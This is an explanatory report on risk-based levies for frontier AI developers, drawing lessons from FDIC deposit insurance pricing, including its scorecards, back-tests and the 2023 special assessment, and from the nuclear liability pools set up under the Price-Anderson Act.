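# Risk-based levies for AI developers: lessons from deposit insurance, nuclear liability pools and environmental bonds

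## What is a risk-based levy, and what is it meant to do?

A risk-based levy is a compulsory charge that is higher for firms assessed as posing a greater risk of harm. The best-known examples come from banking. The United States set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to repay depositors when banks fail. According to the FDIC, the law required it to charge every bank the same rate. In 1993 it began to vary the rate with each bank's risk. *General Guidance for Developing Differential Premium Systems* (2005), a handbook from the International Association of Deposit Insurers, lists the American system as the first recorded scheme of its kind. By the handbook's 2011 update, an estimated twenty-four countries had one.

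According to Rediff's *RBI to roll out risk-based premium model for deposit insurance* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India is replacing a flat rate that dates from 1962 with risk-based rates of 8 to 12 paise per ₹100 of deposits (a paisa is a hundredth of a rupee). Deposits are the exposure base, the quantity to which the insurer applies a rate. The risk rating is the score or class that determines the rate. A bank with ₹1 trillion of deposits would owe ₹800 million at the lowest rate and ₹1.2 billion at the highest, so the riskiest bank would pay 50% more than the safest bank of the same size.

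### When the money moves, and who keeps it

Regulators have four main instruments for making a firm pay for the risks it creates. They differ in when the firm pays and who keeps the money if nothing goes wrong.

| Instrument | When the firm pays | Who has the money if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Premium paid in advance | At regular intervals, before any loss | Usually the insurer or the fund |
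| Retrospective premium | Only after a member of the pool has caused a loss | The firm, which never paid |
| Bond | Before the risky work starts | The firm, which gets it back |
| Tax | At regular intervals, whether or not a loss occurs | The government |

American nuclear operators pay under two of these arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that reactor owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private liability cover. For claims above that amount, federal regulations in the eCFR provide for deferred charges, with each operator paying a pro rata share. Operators pay these charges only if a reactor has an accident, even if it belongs to a competitor.

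Members pay a retrospective premium only after a loss, but the collector then needs every member to be solvent when it calls for payment. Such a premium is also harder to scale to risk. IADI notes that a deposit insurer that collects only after a failure could apply risk-based rates only occasionally, and only if it had a risk profile of each bank available.

A bond is a kind of financial assurance, which means proof that a firm can pay for a future obligation. The firm deposits cash, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, and gets it back after meeting the obligation, such as sealing an oil well. A careful firm loses only the use of the money in the meantime. If capital costs the firm 5 percent a year, a $10 million cash bond costs it $500,000 a year.

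A tax buys the payer no cover at all. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others a corrective or Pigouvian tax. The border between tax and premium can get thin. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that a government could charge AI developers a "premium" for the risk of human extinction, but since nobody would be left to claim, the charge would in effect be a Pigouvian tax. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has a stake in the subject.)

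### Three purposes

A levy can build a fund, compensate victims or deter risk. People often justify a levy by one of these purposes and then design it for another.

A flat-rate levy can build a fund if it raises enough in total. Compensation depends on how much money is available to victims after an accident. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, treats compensation as a separate problem with its own remedies: victims can buy insurance, a public fund can pay them, or the law can require the firms that cause harm to carry insurance. He adds that if compulsory insurance made those firms careless, it might be better to require victims to buy insurance instead.

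A levy deters carelessness only if a firm's bill falls when it reduces the danger. That incentive is equally strong however the proceeds are used. In 2001, when the law restricted its power to charge risk-based premiums to all banks, the FDIC asked Congress to let it charge by risk "independent of the level of the fund". A full fund is a good reason to collect less money in total, but it has no bearing on whether a reckless bank should pay more than a prudent one.

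IADI gives deposit insurers two main reasons to price by risk: to discourage excessive risk-taking and to make charges fairer between banks. The fairness reason would hold even if no bank changed its behaviour. IADI also says the rates should cover the system's funding needs, so one schedule has to serve all three purposes. It warns that differential premiums work best when supervisors identify problem banks early and step in promptly, which implies that pricing alone is not enough.

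### Pricing by expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For a bank, IADI splits expected loss into the probability that the bank fails, the insurer's exposure to that bank, and the loss the insurer would then suffer.

Suppose two firms could each cause a single loss of $10 billion, with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for the safer firm and 1 in 200 for the riskier one. Their expected losses, and so their fair charges before overheads, are $10 million and $50 million a year. A flat charge of $30 million each would raise the same $60 million, but the safer firm would subsidise the riskier one by $20 million a year.

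The flat charge also gives neither firm a reason to improve. Suppose the riskier firm could cut its probability to 1 in 500 by spending $20 million a year on safeguards. Its expected loss would drop from $50 million to $20 million, a net gain of $10 million a year after the spending. The firm keeps that gain under the risk-based charge, but under the flat charge it is out the $20 million. Recalculating the flat rate every year would not fix this. The rate would fall to $15 million each, but the riskier firm would still be $5 million worse off, while the safer firm would save $15 million for doing nothing.

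In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* for the harm. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A charge equal to *p(x)h* makes the firm's own cost equal to this sum. Under a flat charge *T*, a fully insured firm's cost is *x + T*, which it minimises by spending nothing on care.

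Charging a fair price does not guarantee that the fund will have enough money when a loss occurs. At $60 million a year and ignoring interest, the two firms would need about 167 years to save $10 billion, and there is roughly a 63 percent chance that at least one loss occurs before then. Compensation therefore needs a source of money besides premiums, such as borrowing, retrospective calls or a government backstop (a promise to cover losses above what firms and insurers must pay).

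The other problem is estimating the probabilities. There is about a 94 percent chance that neither firm has an accident in ten years, in which case their records would be identical even though one is five times as dangerous as the other. IADI reports that even for banks, most countries lack the history of defaults and losses needed to calculate expected-loss prices accurately. Deposit insurers instead use indicators such as capital and earnings, or supervisors' judgment, as in the scorecards that US regulators apply to banks.

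### How much a firm does, and how carefully

Economists distinguish between two ways a firm can reduce danger, taking more care and doing less of the dangerous activity. In Shavell's driving example, care is how fast someone drives and activity is whether they drive. His survey traces the formal distinction to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), which compares two rules of accident law. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the courts require.

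A negligence rule can lead a firm to take the right amount of care but still engage in too much of the activity. Let *b(z)* be the firm's benefit from engaging in the activity *z* times. The firm should expand until the benefit of one more round equals its full cost, *x + p(x)h*. A firm that has met the standard of care pays only *x*, so it expands past that point. Shavell notes that safety regulation has the same gap, because a firm that complies with the rules does not pay for the accidents that compliance fails to prevent. A levy can charge for that remaining risk, which is probably the best argument for adding one where safety rules already exist.

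A badly set levy also distorts which businesses stay open. If the safer firm in the example earns $20 million a year from its risky business, the business is worth having because it earns more than the $10 million of harm it is expected to do. The flat charge of $30 million would close it. If the riskier firm earns $40 million, it can pay the same charge and stay open, even though its expected harm is $50 million.

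In a working levy, the exposure base mainly influences how much of an activity a firm undertakes, because a larger base means a larger bill, while the risk rating influences how much care the firm takes. If the base grows for reasons unrelated to danger, the levy penalises firms for something other than the risk they create.

### Why liability and voluntary insurance are not enough

The law already makes firms pay for at least some of the harm they do. The usual reason for adding a levy is that a firm cannot pay more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it may cause. In Shavell's example, an injurer who has $30,000 and could do $100,000 of harm treats the accident like one that costs $30,000. If the riskier firm has $2 billion in assets, its expected liability is $10 million a year, while its expected harm is $50 million a year.

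A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets faces a possible liability of $100,000. If it bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go towards the $70,000 it could never have been made to pay. In his model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only above a certain level of wealth. This is why insurance has to be compulsory. Compulsory insurance doesn't increase the assets the firm stands to lose, but according to Trout, the premiums bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time.

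Requiring firms to hold large assets, or to post a bond for the full possible damage, also deals with judgment-proofness, but it may exclude some firms with few assets. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out owners who would willingly have paid the $100,000. In the two-firm example, the equivalent comparison is between a $10 billion bond and a $10 million premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, accepts that both kinds of requirement can improve firms' decisions despite this drawback.

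Insurance has its own drawback, moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, training does not lower the premium, and the utility may skimp on it. Without the policy, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at stake. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads firms to take the best level of care if insurers can observe it, and no care if they cannot. Insurers reduce the problem with deductibles, inspections and policy conditions, but inspections and conditions require someone who can see what the firm is doing. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that judgment-proofness is also moral hazard, with the public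 bearing the uninsured part of the loss.

Adverse selection arises when firms know their own risk better than the insurer does. If the flat $30 million charge is voluntary, the safer firm, whose fair price is $10 million, will tend to leave, and the pool must then charge the remaining, riskier firm $50 million. Making the charge compulsory keeps the safer firm in the pool, but the insurer still can't tell the two firms apart, so the safer firm keeps subsidizing the riskier one until somebody can rate their risk.

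### Why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, combine the judgment-proof problem with a near-total lack of loss history. Friedman, who proposes that they share liability for one another's catastrophes, compares the harm a misused model might do to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion. No developer could pay for the pandemic, but some might be able to pay for Katrina, since Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. Trout also considers a $20 billion liability, roughly the limit of commercial insurance, which those four could survive but many start-ups could not. These figures are from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal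 since. The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate than its size, because no AI accident has yet caused damage even on the scale of Katrina. Without loss data, estimates rest on opinion, which varies enormously. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level event, while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 percent. No levy could compensate anyone for extinction, but if estimates of smaller catastrophes vary as widely, a charge proportional to probability would differ tenfold depending on whose estimate the regulator used.

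## How does deposit insurance price a bank's risk, and how well has it worked?

Hundreds of American banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and hundreds more during and after the 2008 crisis. The FDIC can therefore compare what it charged each bank with which banks failed, which few other collectors of risk-based levies can do.

For its first six decades, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged every bank the same rate. That rate started at about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, or 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020). After its insurance fund grew past $1 billion in 1950, the FDIC began returning part of the premiums to banks. The rebates stopped in the 1980s as bank failures mounted. In 1989 Congress raised the rates and told the FDIC to study risk-based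 premiums, and in 1991 it required the agency to adopt them.

### Nine prices, then almost none

The first risk-based system began in 1993 and sorted banks by capital and by examiners' opinion. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Examiners expressed their opinion in the CAMELS rating, which is confidential and covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (regulators added the S in 1996). Examiners grade each component from 1, the best, to 5. They also use their judgment to give the bank a composite grade, rather than averaging the component grades.

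The FDIC sorted banks into nine cells, using three capital groups and three rating groups. The table shows each cell's yearly premium and the share of its banks that failed within five years, which the FDIC later calculated from data for 1985 to 2000.

| Capital | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 bp; 0.77% failed | 26 bp; 2.67% failed | 29 bp; 6.78% failed |
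| Adequately capitalised | 26 bp; 2.03% failed | 29 bp; 5.51% failed | 30 bp; 14.43% failed |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 bp; 2.30% failed | 30 bp; 7.10% failed | 31 bp; 28.84% failed |

The ranking was right, since failure rates rise along every row and down every column, but premiums varied little between cells. A bank in the worst cell was about 37 times as likely to fail as a bank in the best one, and it paid 35 percent more.

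The FDIC knew this when it set the rates. It had to rebuild its fund to 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and banks in the safest cell had to supply most of the money because most banks were there. It also feared that high premiums would hurt banks that were already weak. If it had kept 23 basis points for the safest cell and scaled the other rates to the failure figures, a bank in the worst cell would have owed about 860 basis points, or 8.6 percent of its deposits, every year, which few banks in that condition could have paid. Charging a struggling bank its full expected loss may cause the failure it is insured against, and the FDIC gave the same reason in 2006 for keeping the weakest banks' rates well below the historical cost of their failures.

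The fund reached its target in 1995 and 1996. Congress then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks for as long as the fund stayed there. From 1997 to 2006 about 95 percent of banks paid nothing for their insurance. Donald Powell, then the FDIC's chairman, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks, with $262 billion in deposits, had never paid a premium. A bank in the safest cell could take on more risk without paying more. The FDIC still charged visibly weak banks up to 27 basis points, but a bank has usually taken its risks some years before it looks weak.

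Congress lifted the ban in 2006. In 2007 the FDIC merged the nine cells into four categories and charged even the safest category between 5 and 7 basis points. The other three paid 10, 28 and 43 basis points. Established banks also received credits totaling about $4.7 billion for their earlier contributions. The financial crisis began within two years of the change. In 2009 the FDIC raised its rates and began to adjust them for how a bank funded itself, because some kinds of debt leave the insurer with more of the loss. In 2011 it replaced the categories for large banks with a scorecard, which it still uses.

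### The scorecard for large banks

By law, a risk-based premium depends on the probability that a bank will cause a loss to the fund, the likely amount of the loss, and the fund's revenue needs. The FDIC's *Assessments* (2016), the rule that set today's small-bank prices, repeats that definition. The first two factors together determine the expected loss. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, a scorecard uses a performance score for the probability and a loss severity score for the amount.

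In *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Risk-Based Assessment System*, a staff memo to the FDIC's board, Murton (2010) calculates the performance score of an imaginary Bank A. Scores run from 0 (lowest risk) to 100 (highest risk), except the CAMELS score, which starts at 25.

| Measure | Bank A's value | Score | Weight in performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average CAMELS rating | 2.2 | 50.60 | 30% |
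| Asset stress: capital as a share of assets | 6.98% | 86.00 | 5% |
| Asset stress: higher-risk assets against capital and reserves | 162% | 100.00 | 17.5% |
| Asset stress: core earnings as a share of assets | 0.67% | 66.50 | 10% |
| Asset stress: troubled loans and other weak assets against capital and reserves | 114% | 100.00 | 17.5% |
| Funding stress: core deposits as a share of liabilities | 60.25% | 24.67 | 12% |
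| Funding stress: liquid assets against possible withdrawals | 69.58% | 65.43 | 8% |
| **Performance score** | | **69.33** | **100%** |

The FDIC first averages the examiners' grades for the six components, using its own weights. Capital and management count for a quarter each, asset quality for a fifth, and the other three for a tenth each. According to LegalFix's *Assessment pricing methods*, a copy of the regulation, an average of 1 converts to a score of 25 and an average of 3.5 or worse to a score of 100. This score makes up 30 percent of the performance score, so examiners can move the performance score by up to 22.5 points.

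The four asset-stress measures have a combined weight of 50 percent, and the two funding measures 20 percent. For each measure, the FDIC sets a safe and a risky cut-off and scores banks linearly from 0 at the safe one to 100 at the risky one. Most of the cut-offs in the 2010 proposal were the 10th and 90th percentiles of large banks over the preceding decade. For capital, the safe cut-off was 13 percent and the risky one was 6 percent. Bank A, at 6.98 percent, is 86 percent of the way from the safe cut-off to the risky one, so it scores 86.

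The score stops rising once a measure passes its cut-off. The cut-off for higher-risk assets was 135 percent of capital and reserves, and Bank A was at 162 percent, so it could have doubled those assets without raising its score on that measure. An earlier draft had included extra charges for extreme values. Banks called them overly punitive, and the FDIC's staff dropped them because they thought the agency could handle extreme cases individually.

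For two of the asset-stress measures, the FDIC calculates a pair of ratios and counts only the worse one, so a bank can't offset a bad ratio with a good one within the same measure. Bank A, for instance, scores 100 for higher-risk assets and 75.22 for fast-growing concentrations in its loan book, and the FDIC counts only the 100.

The very largest banks have a separate scorecard, which uses the same 30, 50 and 20 percent weights but adds measures of trading risk, reliance on short-term funding, and exposure to the bank's biggest counterparties.

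Next comes the size of the loss. The FDIC applies a standard set of assumptions about which creditors would withdraw their money before a failure and how much the bank's assets would then fetch. The resulting loss severity score becomes a multiplier:

*factor = 0.8 + 0.005 × (loss severity score − 5)*

The factor must be between 0.8 and 1.2. The FDIC multiplies it by the performance score to get the total score, which must be between 30 and 90. The FDIC may then raise or lower the total by up to 15 points for significant risks that the scorecard misses. Before raising a score this way, it must notify the bank and its main federal regulator and give them a chance to respond.

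### From score to premium

A total score of 30 earns the minimum rate and a score of 90 the maximum, and between them the rate rises faster and faster. The formula is the cubic curve through those two points:

*rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)*

The constants only make the ends meet. At a score of 30 the bracket comes to 0, and at 90 it comes to 1.

Rates for large banks ran from 3 to 30 basis points under the 2016 schedule. Mitchell (2022), in *Final Rule on Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, recommended the 2-basis-point increase that took effect in January 2023 and made the range 5 to 32. For a score of 60, the bracket is 0.269, so the rate is 5 + 0.269 × 27, or about 12.3 basis points. A bank with that score and a base of $50 billion would pay about $61 million a year, compared with $25 million for the safest bank with the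 same base and $160 million for the riskiest.

Because of the curve, a bank in poor shape gains more from improving. Cutting its score from 90 to 80 saves 8.3 basis points, while cutting it from 50 to 40 saves 2.3. The loss severity factor also matters more than its range of 0.8 to 1.2 suggests. At today's rates, Bank A would pay about 10.5 basis points with the lowest factor, 16.8 with a neutral factor of 1, and 26.1 with the highest.

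The 15-point adjustment can have a similar effect. A bank with a score of 60 and a $50 billion base would pay $37 million after the largest reduction and $101 million after the largest increase. Although the system is mostly arithmetic, the staff's judgment of what the formula missed can cut this bank's bill by about 40 percent or raise it by about 65 percent.

Two smaller adjustments then apply to most banks. Long-term unsecured debt lowers the rate by up to 5 basis points, because those lenders lose their money before the FDIC does. Heavy use of brokered deposits, which a bank gets through middlemen, can raise a weaker bank's rate by up to 10 basis points.

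The exposure base also changed in 2011. Congress replaced domestic deposits with average total assets minus average tangible equity, which is close to a bank's total liabilities. Garnett and colleagues report that banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets but paid 70 percent of its premiums before the change, and about 80 percent afterwards. Banks' risk ratings played no part in that shift. Under the new base, banks could also no longer reduce their premiums by borrowing from sources other than depositors, and some large banks changed their funding in response.

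### A model fitted to failures

The FDIC prices small banks differently because of the amount of evidence available on their failures. Very few banks failed in the years before 2006, so the agency's first statistical model for small banks, built that year, predicted whether examiners would downgrade a healthy bank within twelve months and used a downgrade as a stand-in for failure. Hundreds of small banks then failed, which provided enough data for the model that replaced it in 2016 to estimate the probability of failure itself over three years.

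The FDIC calculates the rate from seven financial ratios and the weighted CAMELS average. The ratios cover capital, profits, loans in default, repossessed property, brokered deposits, asset growth above 10 percent a year, and the mix of loans. The FDIC multiplies each ratio and the CAMELS average by a number derived from the model, then adds up the results and a fixed amount.

The FDIC's long record of industry-wide loan losses lets it charge a bank for a risk before the bank has lost anything on it. To calculate the loan-mix ratio, the FDIC multiplies the share of a bank's assets in each type of loan by the industry's historical write-off rate for that type, then adds up the products. Suppose a bank has 10 percent of its assets in a type of loan that has historically lost 4 percent, and 50 percent in a type that has lost 0.2 percent. The riskier loans add 0.4 to the ratio and the safer ones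 add 0.1, although the bank holds five times as much of the safer type.

Examiners' ratings limit how much a bank's financial ratios can change its rate. Under the current schedule, a small bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 pays between 5 and 18 basis points, a bank rated 3 pays between 8 and 32, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays between 18 and 32. The model applies only to banks that have been federally insured for at least five years. Newer banks fail more often and still follow the older category system.

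No comparable model exists for large banks, because too few of them failed. For the 2011 scorecard, the FDIC's analysts ranked large banks by risk as of the end of 2009, placing those that had failed or needed substantial government support as the riskiest. Statisticians then looked for the measures that best predicted the ranking. The large-bank price is therefore based mostly on the judgment of FDIC staff, rather than on what happened to banks, as the small-bank price is. Designers of a levy on frontier AI, which would cover only a few very large firms, would have even less evidence to start with.

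### Testing the ratings against the record

The best evidence for the FDIC's ratings is that banks it rated as riskier later failed more often, even through the worst banking crisis in a generation. The agency compared its four risk categories of 2007 with failures through 2017. Banks in the safest category paid different rates, so it split them into quarters by rate. Within five years, 0.51 percent of the lowest-paying quarter had failed, rising to 0.83, 1.99 and 4.57 percent in the higher-paying quarters. In the three weaker categories, the figures were 4.82, 13.09 and 60.60 percent.

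The prices matched risk less well. On the 2007 schedule, the worst category paid about nine times the lowest rate, but its banks failed more than a hundred times as often as the lowest-paying quarter. Banks in the riskiest quarter of the safest category failed nearly as often as banks in the next riskier category, but paid at most 7 basis points while those banks paid 10. Fair prices depend on losses as well as failure rates, so these figures don't give them exactly. But for the prices to have been fair, failures of safe banks would have had to cost the fund many times more per dollar of deposits than failures of weak banks. More likely, safe banks were subsidising weak ones, an effect the FDIC has openly acknowledged in its narrow rate ranges.

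The FDIC back-tested the small-bank model by applying the new method to old data, and used an accuracy ratio to measure how well it predicted failures. To calculate the ratio, analysts rank all banks from highest to lowest predicted risk and check how close to the top the failed banks are. The ratio is 1 if every failed bank ranks above every survivor, and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance.

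| Year of prediction | Previous method | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2011 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Most of the gain comes in 2006 and 2007, when a warning would have been most useful. By 2009 nearly any method could identify the failing banks. But these results probably overstate the new method's accuracy. The FDIC fitted the model to bank data through 2011 and failures through 2014, so the model was tested on failures that had already been used to choose its weights. The accuracy ratio also measures only how well a method ranks banks by risk, so a method could score a perfect 1 and still charge the riskiest bank a tenth of its expected loss.

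The 2011 back-test for large banks is weaker still. The FDIC tested how much of the variation in its analysts' 2009 ranking each set of measures could explain. Using data from 2006, the new measures explained 47 percent, the financial and supervisory measures in the existing method 21 percent, and CAMELS ratings alone 13 percent. According to a note in Murton's memo, these percentages come from a separate fit for each year, whereas the scorecard's actual weights are largely averages over four years, so the scorecard as used would have done somewhat worse. The analysts also made their ranking after the crisis, when they knew which kinds of bank had got into trouble. The FDIC also checked whether the same measures could predict actual failure or rescue, and found that they generally could.

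Examiners' judgment is the part of the system most easily copied in other industries, but it was far more informative once the trouble had begun. Examiners' CAMELS ratings explained only 10 percent of the later ranking on 2005 data, compared with 40 percent on 2008 data. Garnett and colleagues say that CAMELS and credit-agency ratings had often been too slow to reflect deteriorating conditions at large banks. But the FDIC decided in 1992, while designing the first system, that examiners learn more about a bank than its published accounts show, and in the nine-cell table their grades separate failures from survivors better than capital does. If the price is meant to reflect risk early, the evidence favours using examiners' ratings together with financial measures, as the scorecard does.

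### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, twelve years after the scorecard took effect. Their failures tested the scorecard on events that nobody had used to design it, which the back-tests had not done.

Since 1993 the FDIC has restricted disclosure of banks' risk classifications because they depend partly on examiners' confidential grades, so the public cannot easily check how accurate they are. But the rate schedule limits what the two banks could have paid. Before any brokered-deposit surcharge, no large bank's rate could exceed 30 basis points in 2022 or 32 in early 2023. For a bank with an assessment base of $200 billion, roughly the size of Silicon Valley Bank, the 2023 range is $100 million to $640 million a year.

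The scorecard also gave little weight to the dangers Silicon Valley Bank faced. The bank had lost heavily on long-dated bonds as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to run. Examiners grade exposure to interest rates under sensitivity to market risk, which makes up 10 percent of a CAMELS average. That average makes up 30 percent of the performance score, so sensitivity to market risk accounts for only 3 percent of the score. None of the scorecard's financial ratios measures the share of deposits above the insurance limit or the unrealised loss on a bank's bonds. Its designers had studied a crisis of bad loans, and the concentration and credit-quality measures together carry 35 percent of the score.

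The government then protected all depositors at both banks, including those with balances above the insurance limit. It did so under the systemic risk exception, which exempts the FDIC from the normal rule that it must choose the cheapest way to close a bank. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of such a rescue through a special assessment. The FDIC began that process in May with *Special Assessments Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023).

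The charge fell on other banks' uninsured deposits above the first $5 billion, rather than on the usual base of total liabilities, on the reasoning that banks with many uninsured depositors had gained most from the rescue. The law firm Orrick (2025) puts the cost to be recovered at about $16.7 billion as of September 2025. Banks paid 3.36 basis points a quarter, but in December 2025 the FDIC (2025) cut the eighth quarterly payment to 2.97 so that the total would match the losses. The eight payments total about 26.5 basis points, or $265 million for a bank with $100 billion of chargeable deposits. If the FDIC collects too much, for example because of its lawsuit with Silicon Valley Bank's former parent, it will credit the difference against regular premiums.

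Surviving banks paid this premium retrospectively, and a cautious bank paid the same rate as a reckless one with equal uninsured deposits. Even at the maximum ordinary rate of 32 basis points, a bank with a $200 billion base would need 26 years to contribute $16.7 billion. The ordinary premiums were not necessarily too low, since insurance works by having many members pay for a few losses, but a failing bank's own premiums should not be expected to cover its failure.

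### Losses that arrive together

A deeper criticism of deposit insurance pricing is that a bank's expected loss does not reflect whether the bank would fail in the same year as others.

If ten banks each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure would cost the fund $1 billion, each bank's fair premium is its expected loss of $10 million a year. If the banks fail independently, a fund of $2 billion will run short only about once in 9,000 years. If they have all lent against the same kind of property and fail together, it will run short once in a hundred years, with a loss of $10 billion. The premiums are the same in both cases, so a bank pays nothing extra for making the same bets as its competitors, even though its failure would then come when the fund is empty and buyers for its assets are scarce. The economists Alan Blinder and Robert Wescott gave the FDIC a general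 warning of this kind in a 2001 report, which Garnett and colleagues cite: premiums that do not accurately reflect risk may distort risk-taking.

The FDIC's rules contain a partial answer. The scorecard aims to separate banks in good times by how they would fare under stress, and the 2009 ranking behind it came at the end of a system-wide crisis. A bank that does badly only when everyone does badly should therefore still get a high risk score. The FDIC also charges directly for one way that failures spread. A bank that holds large amounts of other insured banks' long-term unsecured debt pays 50 basis points on the holdings above 3 percent of its core capital. For the very largest banks, counterparty measures also raise the risk score of a bank that could lose a great deal if a single counterparty collapsed.

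The size of the fund also matters. In *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011), the FDIC simulated its finances from 1950 to 2010 to find out what would have let it get through both crises of that period without raising rates sharply. It concluded that the fund would have needed about 2 percent of insured deposits before each crisis, and that an average rate of 5.29 basis points on the new base would have kept it solvent. The FDIC adopted 2 percent as its long-term target.

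A larger fund protects depositors in a year of many failures, but it does not charge a bank for making such a year more likely, because each bank contributes according to its base and its individual scores. The statutory definition likewise refers to the loss that "an insured depository institution" may cause, not to losses across the system. Judging by the rules, the criticism holds for most of the premium. It is hard to know what to charge instead, because regulators would have to estimate how failures cluster from two or three crises rather than from hundreds of separate banks.

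### Changes under way in 2026

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed changing its rates and the boundary between its two methods. The ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026) reports that the threshold for a large bank would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, which would move 76 banks onto the small-bank method. The loss severity score and the 15-point adjustment would no longer apply to those banks. Their new model would have a better statistical basis, but the FDIC built it from the failures of smaller banks.

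The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would cut initial rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. The bank with a score of 60 and a $50 billion base would save $5 million a year. Because every large bank's rate would fall by the same amount, the riskiest would pay 7.75 times the lowest rate, up from 6.4 times now. Large banks could also earn two discounts of half a basis point each for being easier to close down, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). These discounts would reward a smaller loss if the bank fails and are not directly tied to its chance of failing. Comments on the proposal closed on August 31.

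The argument for lowering banks' premiums is that the deposit insurance fund is in good health. In Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*, FDIC chairman Travis Hill says the fund equals 1.43 percent of insured deposits, above the legal minimum of 1.35 percent. He would keep the 2 percent target but reach it more slowly. Banks would still pay something in good times, unlike in the decade before 2007, but the fund's size is again determining how much they pay.

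Regulators are also revising the CAMELS ratings that feed into every premium. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains that a May 2026 proposal would narrow the management rating and reduce its influence on the composite. Examiners would also have to tie any downgrade to a material risk, according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. Because the FDIC calculates its own average of the six components, a change to the composite alone would have little effect on large banks' premiums. It would affect small banks more, because the composite sets the range for their rates. A change in how examiners grade management would affect all banks. Management makes up a quarter of the average, and therefore 7.5 percent of a large bank's performance score.

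Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) describes comment letters on the proposal. One objection is that material financial risk is a lagging indicator and could displace examiners' forward-looking judgment. The FDIC's back-test partly supports this objection. CAMELS ratings were already late before 2008, so examiners made little use of their freedom to look ahead, though requiring them to show a material risk first seems unlikely to make the ratings earlier. Supporters consider the change overdue and better focused on risk. Other letters ask regulators to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days, which would let outsiders check how failed banks had been rated.

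Examiners will also visit some banks less often. STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026) reports that from September, well-rated banks with up to $6 billion in assets can qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12. The previous limit was $3 billion. The FDIC changes a small bank's premium from the date its rating changes, so a problem that only an examiner would notice may take six months longer to affect these banks' premiums. The ratios from their accounts will still update every quarter.

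## What do nuclear operators pay, and how much of it depends on risk?

Insurers of American nuclear plants set prices mainly by judgment, because they have had only one serious accident to learn from, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The FDIC, by contrast, could check its ratings against hundreds of bank failures. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to arrange cover for harm to the public and, in return, caps their liability. The cover pays for injuries, property damage and the living expenses of people who have to evacuate. Owners insure the plant itself separately.

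### Who pays after an accident

| Source of money | Limit | Who pays | What the charge depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site policy | $500 million per site | Private insurers, out of yearly premiums | The reactor's size, location, design and operating record |
| Retrospective premiums | About $158 million per reactor | Every owner of a large reactor | How many reactors the owner has |
| Surcharge | 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor | The same owners | How many reactors the owner has |
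| Further relief | None set | Whoever Congress chooses | Nothing fixed in advance |

The NRC counts 95 reactors in the retrospective layer, including 94 in operation and a closed unit at San Onofre in California. At $158 million each, they could supply about $15 billion. The site policy and the surcharge bring the total to about $16.3 billion per accident, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the industry owes nothing above that. Congress has committed to considering further relief, but the Act doesn't specify a funding source.

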